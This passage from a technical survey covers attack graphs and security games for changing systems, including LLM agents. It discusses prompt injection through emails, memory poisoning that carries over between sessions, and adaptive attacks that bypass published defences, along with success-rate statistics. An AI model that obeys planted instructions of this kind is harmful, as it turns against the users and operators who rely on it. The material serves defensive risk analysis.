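compared with 0.76 without the attack. The calculation treats the attack as one more random event. A real attacker could wait until the drone is above a crowd or already damaged, and the attack would then no longer be independent of the failures. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about combining the two kinds of probability. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that found no model that precisely represents how safety and security interact.

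Groner and colleagues published the first version of the SAFT-GT toolchain, which generates such trees, in 2023. The 2026 version calculates the average time until the accident at the root of the tree and sends it to the part of the system that plans changes. Pekaric and colleagues write that a falling value means the system has become more secure, but a falling value means the accident is expected sooner. A planner that followed their interpretation would prefer the riskier configuration.

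### Rebuilding only what changed

Small fragments should reduce the work of updating the model. For example, if a system has 40 products with five fragments each, and an update to one library changes its five fragments, the generator can keep the other 195.

Chains need more work, because a chain is out of date if any fragment in it has changed. The 200 fragments form 39,800 ordered pairs, of which 1,970, or about 5%, include at least one of the five. The share rises to about 7% for sequences of three fragments and 23% for sequences of ten. The program can skip sequences that include none of the five, as long as the connections between products stay the same. It can start from each new flaw and search backwards for whatever lets an attacker reach it and forwards for whatever it makes possible.

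Removing a flaw from the graph is harder if the graph contains loops. Suppose administrators patch the flaw that let an attacker become root on a machine. The graph may still contain the facts "the attacker is root" and "the attacker can write to the machine's files", each derived from the other. A program that deletes only facts with no remaining derivation would keep both, and the graph would show an attack that no longer works. The program has to delete everything that depended on the flaw, then restore whatever it can still derive without it.

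Khakpour and Skandylas (2024), in *Compositional Security Analysis of Dynamic Component-based Systems*, measured how much time partial updates save. They divide an attack graph into fragments with one goal each, such as exploiting a command injection flaw in the front end. For each fragment, a program calculates the probability that the attacker reaches the goal, then replaces the fragment with a single step that has that probability. They proved that the resulting higher-level model, which is much smaller, gives the same answers as the detailed one for the class of questions they check. With eight components, this reduced the number of states from 450 million to about 2,000.

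When the system changes, the program rebuilds only the affected fragments. In the example document store, adding a file server closes a route that used SQL injection and opens one that exploits how the new server handles file paths. Of the nine original fragments between the initial reconnaissance and the final system-wide check, seven stay the same and two disappear, and the program adds four new ones.

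They timed the method on ZNN:

| Components at the start | Change | Rebuild all fragments | Update affected fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Remove a server | 3.6 s | 0.6 s |
| 12 | Remove a server | 31.0 s | 11.3 s |
| 12 | Add a server and lower content quality | 33.1 s | 23.9 s |
| 16 | Remove a server | 1,442 s | 570 s |
| 16 | Add a server and lower content quality | 1,457 s | 1,408 s |

With four components, an analysis without fragments took only 0.55 seconds for the first change, so using fragments brought no benefit. With 12 or more components, the analysis without fragments ran out of memory. Partial updating helped most when little had changed. In the last row it saved only 3%, because building the fragments took under 40 seconds. Almost all the remaining time went on checking the upper model, whose number of states still grows exponentially.

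SAFT-GT also skips steps that a change doesn't affect, but its savings are smaller. After a library update, the toolchain can reuse its map of which components exchange messages, which saves only five of the full run's roughly 860 seconds. After an update to the CVE database, it can also reuse the list of installed software, which reduces the run to about 578 seconds.

Even this is far too slow for a drone that switches channels in seconds. An engineer could prepare the trees in advance, but ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 configurations. Attaching the attack trees and calculating a result takes about 25 seconds per configuration, or around seven hours for all of them. Participants in Pekaric and colleagues' workshop also doubted that designers can foresee every configuration.

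Another option is to keep the graph's structure and change only its values. *FASHION* (2019) notes that if a graph already contains every possible edge, any change to the network is a change in probability, such as setting a flaw's probability to zero when it is removed. But the graph then has to include everything that might ever be installed. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) describes a similar tradeoff for graphs with loops, where the first calculation took up to 155 minutes for 15,000 nodes but later changes should require recalculating only small parts.

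### Changes that no CVE records

These methods respond to new software, new connections or new vulnerability records. A company can change what an attacker can do to its AI agent without any of them:

| Change | Effect on the attack graph |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Different success rates for every step that relies on the model, in every agent that uses it |
| A new system prompt, the operator's standing instructions | Different success rates for one agent |
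| A new tool | New edges from any text the agent reads to whatever the tool can do |
| A new memory entry | A new place from which an attacker's text can enter later sessions |

Upgrading a system's language model doesn't necessarily make an attack step harder. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) attacked 34 language models in the same set of situations. Models that reasoned before answering were more secure, but larger models were not more secure than smaller ones.

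An attacker can make the last change in the table without the company's involvement. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document found in a web search can alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. In one attack that Chu cites, the attacker could only send the agent ordinary queries, yet planted false memories 98.2% of the time. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that carry over between sessions, so an analyst has little data for the later steps of such an attack.

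Closing the entry point doesn't remove text that an attacker has already planted. If the email company starts filtering its inbox, a graph built from the new configuration would show no route from outside, even though the assistant's memory might still contain instructions planted last month. The graph needs a fact recording that untrusted text is already in the memory, and someone has to check whether that is true.

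### Graphs built from live runs

A record of what the agent read and wrote can supply that fact. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* proposes a graph format called Agent-BOM, short for "agent bill of materials", with two layers. The static layer lists the models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory the agent can use. The run-time layer records each session, from the outside text that came in, through the agent's goals, reasoning and decisions, to its actions. Edges between the layers show, for example, which memory entry the agent read before it called a tool.

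An auditor finds a suspicious entry, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, then checks details such as permissions and whether the user confirmed the action. If an agent deletes a file, an ordinary log would record the deletion, but the graph could show whether the user's request or a poisoned document led to it.

The researchers built a plug-in that creates these graphs while the agent OpenClaw runs. It reconstructed the attack in all four of their prepared test scenarios, one of which involved memory poisoned in an earlier session. These tests show that the format can represent such attacks, but not how often an auditor would miss one in months of ordinary use. The graph also relies on the agent's recorded reasoning, which may not be the real cause of its actions.

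Analysts of ordinary networks build similar graphs from security alerts. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) regenerated them every hour. On data from one penetration-testing competition, the set grew from 24 graphs with about seven nodes each to 76 graphs with about 18 nodes each after ten hours. The graphs are small enough to rebuild from scratch because they contain only what attackers did, not everything they could do.

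Alerts can also narrow a conventional attack graph. *SoK: Harmonizing Attack Graphs and Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a test in which only 2% of the vulnerabilities analysed were relevant to the network studied. The rest were impossible to exploit there or affected only local services. But if an analyst removed a flaw just because it had triggered no alert, the graph would omit a route an attacker might try next.

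### What does a success rate on a step mean?

An exploit for a software flaw usually works about as well on one copy of a program as on another. A language model's response, however, depends on everything in its context, including instructions, documents and earlier messages as well as the attacker's text. The same input can also produce different responses, so Bazinska and colleagues ran each attack several times. A success rate describes the particular model, context and set of attacks tested.

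Suppose a test finds that hidden instructions in an email work 5% of the time. If an attacker sends 50 emails and each succeeds or fails independently, the probability that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The tries may not be independent, though. If the 5% means that one company in 20 has a vulnerable setup and the others always resist, 50 emails to the same company still succeed with probability 0.05. The attacker may also learn from each failure. If the rate rises by one percentage point after every failed email, 18 emails are enough to pass 0.92. The test result is 5% in both cases, just as it is when the tries are independent.

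The result also depends on whether the attacker keeps the gains from each success. Suppose an attack needs two injections to work, each with a 5% chance. If both must work in the same session and the attacker gets one try at each, the probability of at least one successful attack in 50 independent sessions is about 0.12. If the first success stays in the agent's memory and the attacker gets 50 tries at each step, the probability is about 0.85.

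Khakpour and Skandylas include repeated tries in their model by giving each try three outcomes. In their example, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.7, gives up with probability 0.15, and otherwise tries again. The probability of eventual success is

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.15} \approx 0.82$$

If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with a 5% chance of giving up after each try would eventually succeed half the time. With a 1% chance of giving up, the attacker would succeed 83% of the time. The attacker's patience therefore matters as much as the model's resistance. In Khakpour and Skandylas's version, attackers can give up only at a fragment's last step. They always complete the earlier steps eventually, so the success rates of those steps don't affect the result.

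### How much do success rates rise when attackers adapt?

Many tests use a fixed collection of attacks. Bazinska and colleagues argue that such collections don't fit the particular application or adapt to its defences. They collected 194,331 different attacks through a public game in which people attacked ten kinds of agent application. These attacks fit the applications better than generic ones, but they are also fixed once in the benchmark, so a defence designed after their publication can block them without stopping new ones.

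Attacks designed for a specific defence succeed much more often. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection in agents and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 50%. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

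The researchers were skilled and could study each defence and try many times, so their success rates are closer to a worst case than to what an average criminal would achieve. Even so, a near-zero rate on an attack step may mean only that nobody has yet tried hard to break the defence.

### Alternatives to a single probability

An analyst could give an attack's chance of success as a range, with the lower end from a fixed test and the upper end from testers who adapt to the defence. In the email example, the range would run from 0.05 for one try to 0.92 for 50 independent tries. This overlaps with the earlier estimate of 0.15 to 0.59 for logging in as an employee, so the analyst can't tell which route the company should close first. Using only the 0.05 figure would have put the login first without good reason. The drawback of ranges is that they may often leave the analyst unable to rank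 the routes.

Values could also expire. Each one would carry a date, the model version, the system prompt and the list of tools, and a change to any of these would trigger a new test. Bazinska and colleagues' "threat snapshots" are convenient units for these tests. Each records an agent's situation, the full text the model receives, where the attack is inserted, and how to score the result. If a company has 20 such steps and runs 200 attacks five times on each, every update requires 20,000 model calls, which a program can make automatically. Repeating old attacks doesn't reveal what attackers have learned since, so the collection also needs new attacks.

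Game models treat the attacker's choice as part of the calculation. Suppose a security team can guard only one of two routes each day. An unguarded attack succeeds with probability 0.8 on route A and 0.4 on route B, and a guarded attack succeeds with probability 0.1 on either. With fixed probabilities, the team would always guard A, and an adaptive attacker would move to B and succeed with probability 0.4. If the team instead guards A on a random 70% of days, the attacker's chance is the same on both routes:

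$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

Several researchers have connected such games to attack trees and attack graphs. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) builds a two-player game from a MulVAL attack graph. *Engineering Secure Self-Adaptive Systems with Bayesian Games* (2021) uses games in which players are unsure what kind of opponent they face. Caiazzi, Iannucci and colleagues, in *From attack trees to timed stochastic games*, start from attack trees because they consider low-level models difficult and error-prone to write by hand, even for experts. Their games also account for the time that attacks and defences take. All these models need numbers for each action, and an attacker who discovers an action that isn't in the game can beat the best strategy within it.

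Finally, a graph can be limited to recording whether each step is possible. The earlier rule does this by assuming that anyone who can put text in front of an agent can use its tools. The graph's edges then depend on permissions and connections, so a better attack doesn't make it out of date. Bazinska and colleagues' description of these weaknesses as insecure features rather than bugs to patch supports the assumption, because the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language also makes the models useful.

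An attack graph that treats a possible step as certain overstates the danger from a model that usually resists, by an amount that depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If an inbox accepts unlimited email, treating a 0.92 chance of success as certain makes little difference. If the agent locks out a sender after one suspicious message, each sender has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at the same step, and treating it as certain would greatly overstate the risk unless the attacker can easily create new addresses.
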